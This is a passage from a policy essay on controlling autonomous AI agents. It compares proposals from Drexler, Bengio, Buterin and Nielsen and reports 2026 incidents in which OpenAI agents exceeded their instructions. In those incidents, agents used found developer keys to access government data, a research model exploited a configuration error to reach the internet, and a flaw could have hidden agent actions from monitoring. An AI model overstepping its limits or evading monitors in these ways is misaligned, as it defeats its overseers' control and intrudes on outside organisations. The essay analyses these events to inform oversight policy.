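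Autonomy can be expensive for the companies that use it. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned in 2012 and lost over $400 million in less than an hour, before anyone could work out what was wrong. Other firms continued to use automated trading.

OpenAI had a similar experience with its own agents in 2026. It halted development of its models after the July attack on Hugging Face, and again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the second halt came within hours of a disclosure that agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer. On the Department of Education's site, agents found keys meant for software developers and used them to access data, all of which turned out to be public. Others copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange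 Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

The immediate reason for the September pause was that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported a separate flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

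The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Condon writes that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. An 11-day pause is 3% of a year, whereas a company that kept even a tenth of its digital work at human pace would give up about nine-tenths of its possible speed. On these figures, a company would need a great many such pauses before they slowed it more than constant steering would. The figures leave out lost trust, lawsuits and the chance of something much worse than the incidents so far.

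In response, OpenAI blocked internet access, patched software, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut systems down. These measures restrict what agents can reach, much as Drexler's limits and Buterin's sandbox do, but let the agents keep working at full speed within those restrictions.

It is unclear whether any agreement can hold everyone back, although the competition argument implies that none can. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. Companies that fear each other might well do this, since each would rather slow down with its rivals than alone. President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", giving its lead over China as the reason.

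Nielsen is more hopeful than Buterin about restraint and argues that people have been good at giving up technologies that were profitable but dangerous. An agreement could be useful without including everyone, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. A deal among them would cover the most dangerous agents until training became cheap enough for others to catch up. Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence want much more, and nobody has yet tested whether governments would enforce even the smaller deal.

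### Which reply holds best

Drexler's reply is the strongest in the near term because it slows companies down the least, so the fewest of them have a reason to abandon it. It also fits the evidence that people and AI do better when they divide the work. OpenAI's repairs suggest that a company under heavy pressure will accept limits on what its agents can reach more readily than it will slow them down. The drawback is that people see less of what happens within each task, which may be long and dangerous.

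Bengio's guardrail would cover that gap at a cost companies could bear, and would be the better answer if it existed and worked. Buterin is probably right that people with ordinary tools can't keep up in digital work, but the merger he relies on is much further off than the agents are. Augmentation helps as long as people are the stronger partner, and how long that lasts depends on how fast AI improves.

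None of this stops a company that wants an open-ended agent and accepts the risk. That company would adopt Drexler's limits only if its customers, insurers or government insisted on them, so his reply depends on some of the rules that Bengio is asking governments to write.
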